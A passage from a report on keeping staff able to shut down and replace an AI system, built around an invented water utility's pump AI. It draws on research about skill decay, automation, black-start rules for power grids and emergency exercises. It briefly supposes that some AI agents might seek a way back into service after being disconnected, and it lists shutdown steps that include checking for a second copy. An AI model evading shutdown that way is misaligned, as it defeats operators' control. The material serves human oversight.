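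The seven doctors mainly forgot facts that would fit on a card, such as the name of a view or the angle of the probe. With a card, they might have recovered many of the 13 points they lost. But the oil-rig students had a guide on screen the whole time, and their scores still fell substantially. Neither experiment compared people with and without an aid, so neither shows how much an aid helps. Together, they suggest that a written aid can replace some of a person's memory but not all of the skill.

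A card should help most when a procedure has many steps and nothing prompts the next one. When somebody takes a rifle apart, the parts still attached give some clue about what to remove next, but a command line gives almost none. To stop an AI agent on a server, an engineer may have to disable the program that restarts it, stop the agent, revoke its credentials and check for a second copy, in that order. An engineer who last did this a year ago could easily forget the first step.

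Some parts of a shutdown are much harder to write down:

| Step | What a card can hold | What staff still have to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Which gauges to read, and how often | Recognizing a tank level that is wrong for the time of night |
| Decide | The limit at which to stop the AI, and who may do it | Judging signs that no written limit covers |
| Cut off | The order of the steps, account names and phone numbers | Finding and working the controls quickly |
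| Run without the AI | Safe starting settings for each pump | Adjusting the pumps as demand changes |
| Restart | The conditions for restarting and the order of the checks | Judging whether somebody has really fixed the cause |

Repeating a drill may not improve judgement much either. In one study that Main and Anderson reviewed, regular testing of 27 trainee surgeons during their research years reduced their mistakes in following set procedures, but not in choosing an approach to the operation. The utility's staff might likewise become very good at turning off the pump AI but remain slow to recognize when they should. To practise that judgement, they need varied cases, including some in which the AI is working correctly and they should leave it on.

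Adjusting pumps by hand is probably the most durable of these skills for people who have done it for years. They can see the tank level respond and correct their mistakes, and they may have practised far beyond the basic standard. A worker who joined after the AI arrived needs full training rather than a refresher, because they never learned the skill.

Cards also go out of date when a software update moves a menu or renames an account. Even staff who remember the old steps perfectly may make mistakes after an update, by following those steps from habit. One long-standing theory of skill decay holds that newly learned skills interfere with older ones, and frequent changes to an AI system could lead staff to confuse two versions. The utility should therefore repeat the drill after any update that changes the controls, even if staff practised the previous week.

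Staff should practise with the card in hand, since that is how they will use it in an emergency. To find out whether the card works, a manager could give it without warning to someone who hasn't practised for six months, have them follow it on a safe test system, and time only the first attempt.

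## What working with automation does to operators' skill

Between drills, the staff of the invented water utility spend every shift watching the pump AI work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that watching doesn't keep operators in practice, because people stay able to do a job by doing it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, where computers were taking over control from people. The argument has five steps:

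1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People keep whatever is left, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner.
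3. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily if they rarely use it. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute.
4. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than routine work ever demanded.
5. The better the automation, the less often they practise. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

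A rusty operator also has trouble interpreting the results of their own actions. Suppose a worker at the utility starts a second pump and the tank level keeps falling. Someone who ran the pumps yesterday would suspect a burst main, but someone who last ran them two years ago can't tell whether a main has burst or they chose the wrong pump.

Bainbridge offered few measurements, but knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the staff would otherwise switch the process to manual. Running it by hand probably kept those staff in practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if the company won't allow that.

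The argument covers several effects, which call for different remedies:

| Effect | Whom it affects | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Existing skill fades | Staff who once did the job by hand | Refreshers |
| Skill never forms | Staff who joined after the automation | Full training, with time in control |
| People lose track of the process | Anyone who supervises, however skilled | Clear displays, and time to catch up before taking over |

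### Sixteen pilots without their computers

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA flight simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All of them had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

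The pilots could still fly by hand. They strayed from their course in one of 48 assignments, and from their altitude in five, while approaching the airport area without the aids. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero and one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. A flight management computer normally stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. Without it, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must give up the attempt, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without a serious error. Nearly all of them could still work the older navigation equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

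The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 followed them until a stall warning went off. The night shift at the water utility would be in a similar position if the alarm agent failed.

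Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so their results can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, or that automation caused the loss. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills better. That may be right, but pilots whose minds wander during a test may also make more mistakes even if they have lost no skill.

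As in the 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay, the mental part of the job was the weak point.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

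The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Lack of practice can hardly explain this, since the doctors were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. This would matter a great deal in a shutdown, because staff would be least attentive just after losing the AI.

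But the doctors may not have got worse. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, which would be odd if the AI helped and the patients were the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that the doctors found about as many advanced growths as before.

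A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

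| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. But the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect there may disappear once the AI is gone.

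*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in detection in rooms without AI. The researchers installed AI in half the examination rooms of one Japanese centre and compared 4,712 patients over three years.

Together, these studies make it doubtful that AI quickly damages the skill of experienced doctors. They are much weaker evidence about the water utility, whose staff have left the pumps to the AI for three years. The Polish and Japanese centres kept doing many procedures without AI, and the Norwegian doctors used it for only months.

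### Newcomers who learn with the answer beside them

New operators at the utility have no old skills to lose, and whether they become skilled depends on what they learn while the AI does the work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them junior. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a code library they had never seen. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

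The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The group without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone, which Anthropic thinks is how they learned. This suggests that staff may not learn to catch an AI's mistakes by working with it.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four programmers who had it do everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. But these groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

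*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger randomized trials, with 1,222 people in all. In one, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI, which the researchers then removed without warning. On three further problems, those who had lost the AI got 71 percent right, compared with 77 percent for those who never had it. Those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers got 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints got 76 percent. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some of the difference may reflect how hard people tried.

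An experiment in Argentina found the opposite. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with or without AI, and were paid according to how well they did. In a follow-up without AI, people who had used it did no worse than the rest, and the less educated did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations).

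Cruces and colleagues asked people about the problem they had just worked on, while Liu and colleagues gave participants new problems. A worker at the utility may be able to explain the schedule the AI produced last night but unable to draw up tonight's.

All these tests took place within minutes of people using the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that such results don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also describes a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later scores, but an AI tutor designed to support learning avoided most of the harm.

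There is less evidence on long-term effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users linked to two elite contests. People again chose how to use AI, so the study can't show what caused the difference.

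An employer could easily overlook the problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that existing records of AI use are much better at showing how people apply the skills they already have than how they form new ones. The utility's reports would show a new worker and a veteran achieving the same results, because the AI is choosing the pumps for both.

### Losing track of the plant

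Even a highly skilled operator can't take over well without knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Researchers call this situation awareness, which is knowing a system's current state, what that state means and where the system is heading.

Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from automation hasn't had that time. They can't make up for it by watching closely throughout a shift, because even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making staff write down the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

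Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a main starts to leak, the pump AI may run the pumps harder and keep the tanks at their usual level. The staff see nothing wrong until the pumps can't keep up. If they switch the AI off before then, they take over a system with a leak they don't know about.

Experiments mostly support this worry. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people benefited most from automation that carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found a similar trade-off, which its supporters call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

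It is less clear that the effect holds for experts in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had expert operators do realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that in another complex control task, more automation reduced people's workload even during disruptions, and the highest level gave the most consistent performance. This result favours keeping automation on during a disruption, but it doesn't show how people cope when the automation itself is the problem.

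### The case for letting a skill go

People have let many skills go without regret, and there is a reasonable argument for letting some of these go too. Practice takes time, and people who do a job by hand to keep up their skill may do it worse than the machine would have.

Colonoscopy shows how strong the argument can be. *Colorectal Cancer*, a medical review, cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20 percent in relative terms. Applied to the Polish doctors' original 28.4 percent, that gives about 34 percent. Suppose the whole Polish decline was real, so that doctors without AI now manage only 22.4 percent. Patients as a group would still be better off as long as the AI was working just over half the time. (Some studies in ordinary practice have found no benefit from the AI, in which case this sum doesn't hold.)

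The sum works because a failure there does limited harm. If the AI is off for a day, doctors miss some growths that they would have found with it, or they postpone the appointments. At the water utility, staff need the skill precisely because the AI has failed, and the AI's good average record is no help to them on that night. That record may also depend on their skill:

*dry nights per year = serious AI failures per year × (1 − chance that staff rescue the service)*

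Suppose that before the AI, human mistakes left the city without water once in ten years. These figures are invented:

| Serious AI failures | Chance that staff rescue the service | City runs dry |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 90% | Once in 50 years |
| Every 5 years | 30% | Once in 7 years |
| Every 50 years | 0% | Once in 50 years |

In the first row, the AI has made the city much safer. In the second, the AI is no worse, but the staff have lost their skill, so the city would be better off without the AI. The last row is the strongest case for letting the skill go, because an AI that almost never fails is safer than the old system even if nobody can take over from it.

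So the disagreement is largely about how often the AI will fail, and the utility can't know this after three good years. An AI that fails once every five years on average has a better than even chance of getting through three years without a failure. The provider may also replace the model before anyone has enough experience to judge it.

The utility can still let some skills lapse. Staff don't need to match the AI at buying cheap electricity, because paying too much for a few nights does little harm, but they do need to be able to keep water in the tanks. Where a process can stop safely and cheaply, Bainbridge recommended shutting it down automatically.

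### Who still knows what normal looks like

Operators can notice that an AI is misbehaving only if they know what the plant looks like when the AI is working properly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper revisiting Bainbridge's work, repeats the point that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

In 1983, the people watching automated plants were mostly former manual operators. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The AI at Yokkaichi may depend on its older staff's skills in the same way.

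Suppose everyone at the utility had run the pumps by hand when the AI arrived, a tenth of the staff leave each year, and their replacements learn the job only with the AI. After *n* years, the share of staff who have ever run the pumps by hand is about 0.9 to the power *n*. If the utility pairs its night workers at random, the chance that neither has done it is about the square of the share who never have.

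| Years since the AI arrived | Staff who have run the pumps by hand | Night shifts on which neither worker has |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 7% |
| 10 | 35% | 42% |
| 20 | 12% | 77% |

Retirement probably makes the loss of skill worse, since the most experienced people leave first. The utility could slow the loss by putting a veteran on every night shift, but only while it has enough veterans.

The veterans' knowledge also gets out of date. The AI may fill the tanks at hours when operators never did, because electricity is cheap then. A veteran could mistake this for a fault, while a newcomer who has seen only the AI's pattern might assume a bad schedule is just another of its unusual choices. To judge a schedule well, an operator has to know both how the AI usually runs the plant and what the plant can safely do.

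Outsourcing can split that knowledge between companies. The provider's engineers know what the model's output usually looks like but may never have seen the city's tanks, while the utility's staff, who know the tanks, can't see why the model chose a schedule. If the utility also hires a contractor to run the control room, the people who understand the plant may leave when the contract ends.

A contractor, however, might maintain the skill better than the utility could. A team that looks after 50 waterworks would deal with AI failures far more often than the staff of any one plant, and could stay in practice through real work. This would work well for failures that happen one at a time, but if a faulty update reached all 50 plants on the same night, most of them would have to manage with whoever was in the building.

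## How power grids stay ready for a black start

A black start means restarting a grid after a total collapse without electricity from outside. Most control-room staff will probably never do one, so they can't stay in practice by dealing with real failures, as a contractor that looks after 50 waterworks could. The industry tries to maintain the skill with rules, payments and tests, and its record gives some idea of how well an organized effort works.

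### Restarting a dead grid

A power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and fuel equipment, and a plant with steam turbines may need up to a tenth of its capacity for this. Normally the station generates this power itself or draws it from the grid, but after a total blackout it can do neither.

Staff therefore begin with the few plants that can start alone, and use those to start the rest.

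| Step | What staff do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start a unit | Use a battery or diesel generator to start a hydroelectric plant or gas turbine | The battery is flat, the fuel runs out or a pipe freezes |
| Energize a path to a larger plant | Close breakers one after another along a planned route, the cranking path | Voltage climbs too high on a long line with little load, or a large transformer draws a surge that trips a breaker |
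| Add load | Reconnect customers in small blocks as more generators start | Too large a block drags the frequency down, and generators disconnect to protect themselves |
| Join the islands | Match the frequency and voltage of separately restored areas, called islands, before connecting them | A poor match sends a surge through both islands |

Adding load is delicate because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the spinning generators supply the extra energy by slowing down, which lowers the frequency. At first it falls at this rate:

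*fall per second = normal frequency × added load ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)*

*H* is the number of seconds the generators could supply their full output using only the energy stored in their rotation. If *H* is 4, the normal frequency is 60 hertz, and staff add 5 megawatts of demand to an island with 100 megawatts of generators, the frequency starts to fall at 0.375 hertz per second. On a grid with 50,000 megawatts of generators running, the same added demand would make it fall 1/500 as fast.

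Generators have automatic controls that correct this, but the controls typically take about 3.5 seconds to begin, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a report by FERC, the US energy regulator. By then the island's frequency would have fallen by about 1.3 hertz. If staff added another block before the frequency recovered, they could black out the island.

Staff also have to guess how much power each block will draw. After hours without power, most of a district's heaters or air conditioners come on together, so the district draws more than it did before the blackout. A wrong guess can force staff to start over with less charge in the batteries that keep substation controls working. Most companies design those batteries to last eight hours, according to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025).

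### What the American rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* covers transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines, and the owners of black start plants. *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* covers reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide region. NERC's 2025 study treats both as current.

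| Task | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Review the restoration plan | Transmission operator | Every year |
| Show that the plan would work, by simulation, testing or analysis of real events | Transmission operator | Every five years |
| Test each black start unit | Plant operator | Every three years |
| Train control-room staff in restoration | Transmission operator and coordinator | Every year |
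| Train field staff who have unusual tasks in a restoration | Transmission and distribution companies | Two hours every two years |
| Train the plant staff who start black start units | Plant operator | Two hours every two years |
| Hold restoration drills, exercises or simulations | Coordinator | Twice a year |
| Ask each company in the plan to join one | Coordinator | At least every two years |

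The plan has to identify every black start unit by name, location, capacity and type, and set out the cranking paths and the limits for voltage and frequency. A coordinator outside the company then has 30 days to approve or reject it. After an unplanned permanent change to the grid that affects the plan, the company has 90 days to submit a revised one. If a black start plant loses some of its capability, its operator has to tell the transmission operator within 24 hours.

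In a unit test, staff start the generator with no support from the grid and energize a bus, a conductor in a substation that links several circuits. If they can't energize a bus during the test, they may instead confirm that the generator could, for instance by checking the breaker's controls. They don't have to start the next power station, and a company can cover that part of the plan with a computer simulation.

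*Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by FERC, NERC and regional bodies, recommends that tests also energize the transmission line and the next generator where feasible. Some companies did extra testing and used the results to correct their plans.

The training requirement for plant staff looks thin given the research on skill decay. If staff forgot as quickly as the water utility's workers do on the invented exponential curve, their chance of success would fall from 95 percent to 28 percent between sessions. They probably forget more slowly, because they run the same plant every day and a black start uses many of the same skills. Most plants in NERC's 2025 study also trained their staff every year, more often than the standard requires.

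The generator has to be shown to start, but neither standard sets a pass mark for the people who start it. They only have to be trained, and a plant operator complies by keeping the training material and dated records of who attended.

### Paying for a service that nobody uses

An owner has little commercial reason to keep a plant ready for a black start. The plant needs extra equipment, stored fuel and staff time, and it may never have to restart the grid. Grid operators therefore pay for readiness. In California and New York, they reimburse owners for their costs through a charge on electricity. The New England operator pays a flat rate per unit of capacity, and the Texas operator invites owners to bid for contracts.

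When FERC studied the Texas system, the grid operator had just lengthened its black-start contracts from two years to three, to give plant owners more certainty and make changes to plans less frequent. For contracts starting in 2024, it also planned to require enough backup fuel on site to run each unit at full output for 72 hours, though it could waive this if too few plants qualified.

Even with payment, fewer plants apply than the operator would like, and the number has fallen over time. Some owners blame the burden of complying with the standards. They also complained about the paperwork, which staff had to sign by hand and scan.

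The operator found in simulations that it had bought enough black start capacity. But it assumed that gas would keep flowing to the plants during a blackout, although parts of the gas network need electricity.

Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard also sets a target for the result. It requires the system operator to be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The operator has until 31 December 2026 to meet the standard, partly by contracting with plants that can start without power from the grid. A target like this is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a rule about training hours. But nobody will black out a region to check it, so the operator still has to rely on models and partial tests.

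### Restoring the grid without its computers

Control-room staff normally watch and operate the grid through SCADA, a system that collects readings from substations and sends commands back. An energy management system uses those readings to calculate whether the grid is secure. After hackers took over control screens in Ukraine in 2015, American officials wanted to know whether power companies could do a black start without either system. Doing so is the power industry's closest parallel to running a service without its AI.

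FERC (2017) worked with NERC and its regional bodies to study eight companies. They read the companies' procedures, visited each company and asked what would happen if its systems failed in various ways during a blackout. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with many more people.

The companies would send field crews to substations to operate breakers and read meters. The crews would phone or radio their readings to the control room, where support staff would record them in spreadsheets. Other staff, known as "pinners" at some companies, would mark the state of each line on paper diagrams with pens or coloured pins. The control room would get the frequency by calling a power station, whose staff can read and control it with the plant's own equipment.

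Losing some advanced software would matter little at first. The programs that estimate the state of the whole grid and predict the effect of a failure are designed for a running grid, so they are of no use in an area still without power. They become important later, when staff join large islands and there are too many readings for people to track by hand. Several companies planned to use earlier simulations or a separate computer model if they lost these programs.

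Many of the difficulties were mundane. Substation meters usually show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so staff need conversion tables. The delay on satellite phones makes conversation harder. Crews would typically work 12-hour shifts in buildings that might have a cot but often have no food, water or toilet. Roads might be jammed, so one company had arranged for helicopters. Another pointed out that fuel trucks might be stuck behind garage doors that need electricity to open.

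The companies also needed people to do jobs that weren't normally theirs. Some planned to have line maintenance or construction workers read substation meters. After an exercise, one company decided these workers needed periodic refresher training. Other companies kept instructions and diagrams on paper at the substations. At one company, field staff carried the restoration procedures in their vehicles.

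A few companies had practised a black start without SCADA by 2016. Filling in the forms for meter readings during training, for instance, helped them improve the forms. Most of the eight companies had trained for a loss of SCADA during normal operations but hadn't included one in their restoration exercises. FERC recommended adding it, and suggested using a training simulator with its remote controls turned off. Trainers could enter each step crews would carry out by hand, and the simulator would show whether the grid stayed up.

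So the finding that all eight companies could manage rests largely on what they said and wrote. The investigators also chose companies partly because they considered them competent, and looked for ones with experience of blackouts or severe weather, so a typical company might do worse. But the plans are much more convincing than a promise to "switch to manual", because the companies had thought about who would go where and what they would do on arrival.

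The water utility would also need extra people. Its two night workers could perhaps choose the pumps themselves, but they would also have to read gauges, answer the phone and keep a log. A power company can call in line workers and engineers from across its territory, but the water utility might have to borrow someone from the billing department, who would be much more useful after an hour of training.

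### South Australia, 2016

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission lines in South Australia. Several wind farms cut their output, and the main link to neighbouring Victoria overloaded and disconnected. At 4:18 pm the whole state lost power, affecting about 850,000 customers.

The state had two contracted black start plants. Both had passed earlier tests, but neither delivered the service. The Australian Energy Market Operator found that at one plant, the order in which staff switched on the equipment tripped a breaker before the large generator could start. At the other, the emergency diesel generator broke down.

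Staff restored the grid with power from Victoria instead. The first customers had electricity again within about three hours. By midnight, staff had restored 80 to 90 percent of the demand they could reach with the lines still standing. Some customers in the north waited until 11 October.

Two failures are a small sample, but they suggest that passing a test is weaker evidence than it looks. If each plant had a 90 percent chance of working, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one blackout out of a hundred. If each had a 50 percent chance, both would fail in one out of four, which is 25 times as often. The market operator recommended making tests more like a real blackout.

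### Texas, 2021

Texas came within minutes of needing a black start in February 2021. During a severe freeze, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of service for more than two days, equal to nearly half the state's record winter demand. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that operators cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand to save the grid, the largest deliberate cut in US history.

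If the grid had collapsed, many of the plants meant to restart it might not have been able to run. Texas RE (2024), the regional reliability body, reported that 82 percent of the black start units and the units next in line were unavailable during the storm. That is a very poor result for equipment that exists only for emergencies, but the units were not necessarily all out at the same time, so a restart might still have been possible.

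The cold that nearly brought down the grid also disabled the plants meant to restart it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that people had assumed were independent. Buying more black start plants helps much less if they all burn gas and freeze in the same cold.

A similar thing happened further east in December 2022, when more than 150 black start units, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during Winter Storm Elliott. About three quarters of those units ran on gas. That storm led to NERC's 2025 study, which found that several weaknesses remained:

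- Of 79 companies that answered, 42 percent lacked guaranteed contracts for gas, its delivery or both.
- Only three of 11 reliability coordinators had criteria for how much backup fuel a plant must have and how long it must be able to run.
- About half the units could use a second fuel, but only a small number of their operators had tested starting on it. At least one unit had to start on gas before it could switch.
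- Most companies hadn't looked into whether their supplier of backup fuel could deliver during a blackout.
- Most companies involved in restoration used simulators for training, but NERC found no sign that the scenarios included extreme cold.

A blackout can turn off the electric pipe heaters that are part of a plant's winter protection. NERC noted that its cold-weather standard doesn't specifically address this problem. One participant told the investigators that cold shouldn't affect a black start, because staff would already have put the winter protection in place. The company had plans for cold and for blackouts, but seems not to have considered what would happen if it needed both at once.

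The water utility could easily make the same mistake. It might test its fallback on a mild afternoon with the internet working. But the AI is most likely to be needed, and perhaps most likely to fail, during a storm that has also cut the phone lines and kept the relief workers at home.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, rising voltage set off a cascade of generator disconnections that blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Spain was receiving power from France again by 12:44 and from Morocco by 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants also began black starts.

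Portugal had two black start plants. Early attempts to use them failed, but staff got the restarts going at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain reached the Portuguese grid at 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22, roughly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 15.5 hours after it.

Staff who had probably never restored a national grid did so overnight, which is the best evidence that the industry's approach works. But they had help from countries that still had power, as South Australia did from Victoria. Neither case shows how long a restoration would take if the neighbours had also lost power, and NERC found that American companies generally don't include imported power in their plans.

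| Event | Black start plants | Help from neighbours | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Both failed | Victoria | About 8 hours for most of the demand staff could reach, 13 days for the last customers |
| Texas, 2021 | 82% unavailable during the storm, including the next units in line | Not needed for a restart | The grid did not collapse |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Worked, after failed attempts in Portugal | France and Morocco | About 12 hours for Portugal's transmission grid, 15.5 for Spain's |

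In these cases, equipment, fuel and untested combinations of circumstances seem to have caused more trouble than operators forgetting what to do. This is a mildly encouraging sign about training, but investigators may also have missed some lapses, since a broken diesel generator is much easier to identify than an operator who took an extra hour because they were out of practice.

### What carries over to AI

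An organization that depends on AI could copy much of this. It could list the equipment and people that make up its fallback, as a restoration plan lists each black start unit. It could pay for the fallback as a separate service, so that nobody has to justify the expense by how often the fallback is used. It could test the fallback at fixed intervals and have an outsider approve the plan.

But a black start is easier than an AI shutdown in several ways. A blackout is obvious, so nobody has to notice it by reading a gauge or persuade a manager that it is real. At the water utility, noticing and deciding took 190 of the 208 minutes needed to stop the AI. A drill modelled on a black start would practise neither, because it would begin with the AI already off.

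Grids also change slowly. A company can test a generator every three years because the machine will probably be much the same at the next test. If an AI provider replaces its model every four months, a utility that tests every three years would go through nine models between tests. The manual fallback might not change much, but the signs of misbehaviour and the steps for disconnecting the AI could. The utility would do better to copy the rule about revising the plan after a change, with a much shorter deadline than 90 days.

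Many organizations share control of a grid, as they do with an AI system, but the standards give each power company a role and put a coordinator above them. However, FERC found that the required restoration plans don't fully account for how much the electricity and gas industries depend on each other, and it called for a joint plan. A water utility has even less influence over a cloud company than a power company has over its gas supplier, and it usually has no coordinator to turn to.

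Finally, a grid can behave in complicated ways, but it does not act against its operators. A line that staff have disconnected won't look for another route back into service, as some AI agents might. The nearest equivalent on a grid is an intruder in the control system. The companies that FERC interviewed said that if they weren't sure they had dealt with the cause, they might keep the restored islands separate so that a second attack couldn't black out everything at once. Giving the AI back one pump before the rest is a similar precaution.

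The utility has a large advantage over grid companies, which can't black out a city for practice and have to rely on simulators and tests of single plants. The utility can turn off its pump AI on a quiet afternoon, with the tanks full and an experienced operator standing by, and see whether the night shift can run the pumps.

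## What emergency exercises improve and what they miss

Turning off the pump AI on a quiet afternoon would test whether staff at the invented utility can run the pumps, but not whether they would notice a bad schedule or dare to act on it. Exercises differ in which parts of a shutdown they test, and an organization that runs only the easiest kind may feel much better prepared than it is.

### Four kinds of exercise

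*The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the response to a terrorist attack, explains that emergency planners distinguish exercises in which people talk from those in which they act. In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, staff describe what they would do in an imagined emergency. Tabletops are fairly easy to organize, and planners often run one before trying anything more complicated. The table lists three kinds of exercises in which people act.

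| Kind | At the water utility | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through a night when the pump AI misbehaves | Nobody knows who may order a stop, or has the provider's night number | Whether the switch works, and how long each step takes |
| Function test | Staff turn the switch and check that the pumps ignore new schedules | A broken switch or an expired password | Whether anyone would decide to use it |
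| Full-scale exercise | Staff stop the AI, run the pumps for a night and restart it | Too few people, missing tools, lost skills | How staff do without weeks of warning |
| No-notice test | A manager starts the exercise on an ordinary night | What the people on duty can do at the first attempt | Any difficulty the manager didn't think of |

Even a no-notice test usually begins with someone announcing it, so staff don't have to detect the problem themselves. To test detection, a manager could feed a falling tank level into a training copy of the control screen during a shift and measure how long staff take to react.

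Large exercises often fall between these kinds. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2023) describes a March 2022 exercise in which more than 2,000 people carried out their response plans for a simulated cyberattack on infrastructure and practised coordinating and sharing information.

The US Energy Department's Liberty Eclipse project uses real equipment. *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an exercise in which a team attacks an isolated power system on an island in New York, and power companies' computer and grid staff have to detect the attack and respond together. The paper notes that few grid operators would allow this on a live system. Staff can make mistakes on the island without blacking out a town, but they are practicing on a grid that isn't their own.

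### What researchers have measured

Exercises are meant to give people practice and to show an organization the gaps in its plans. There is reasonable evidence that people come away more confident and more familiar with the plans, but much less that they then do better in an emergency.

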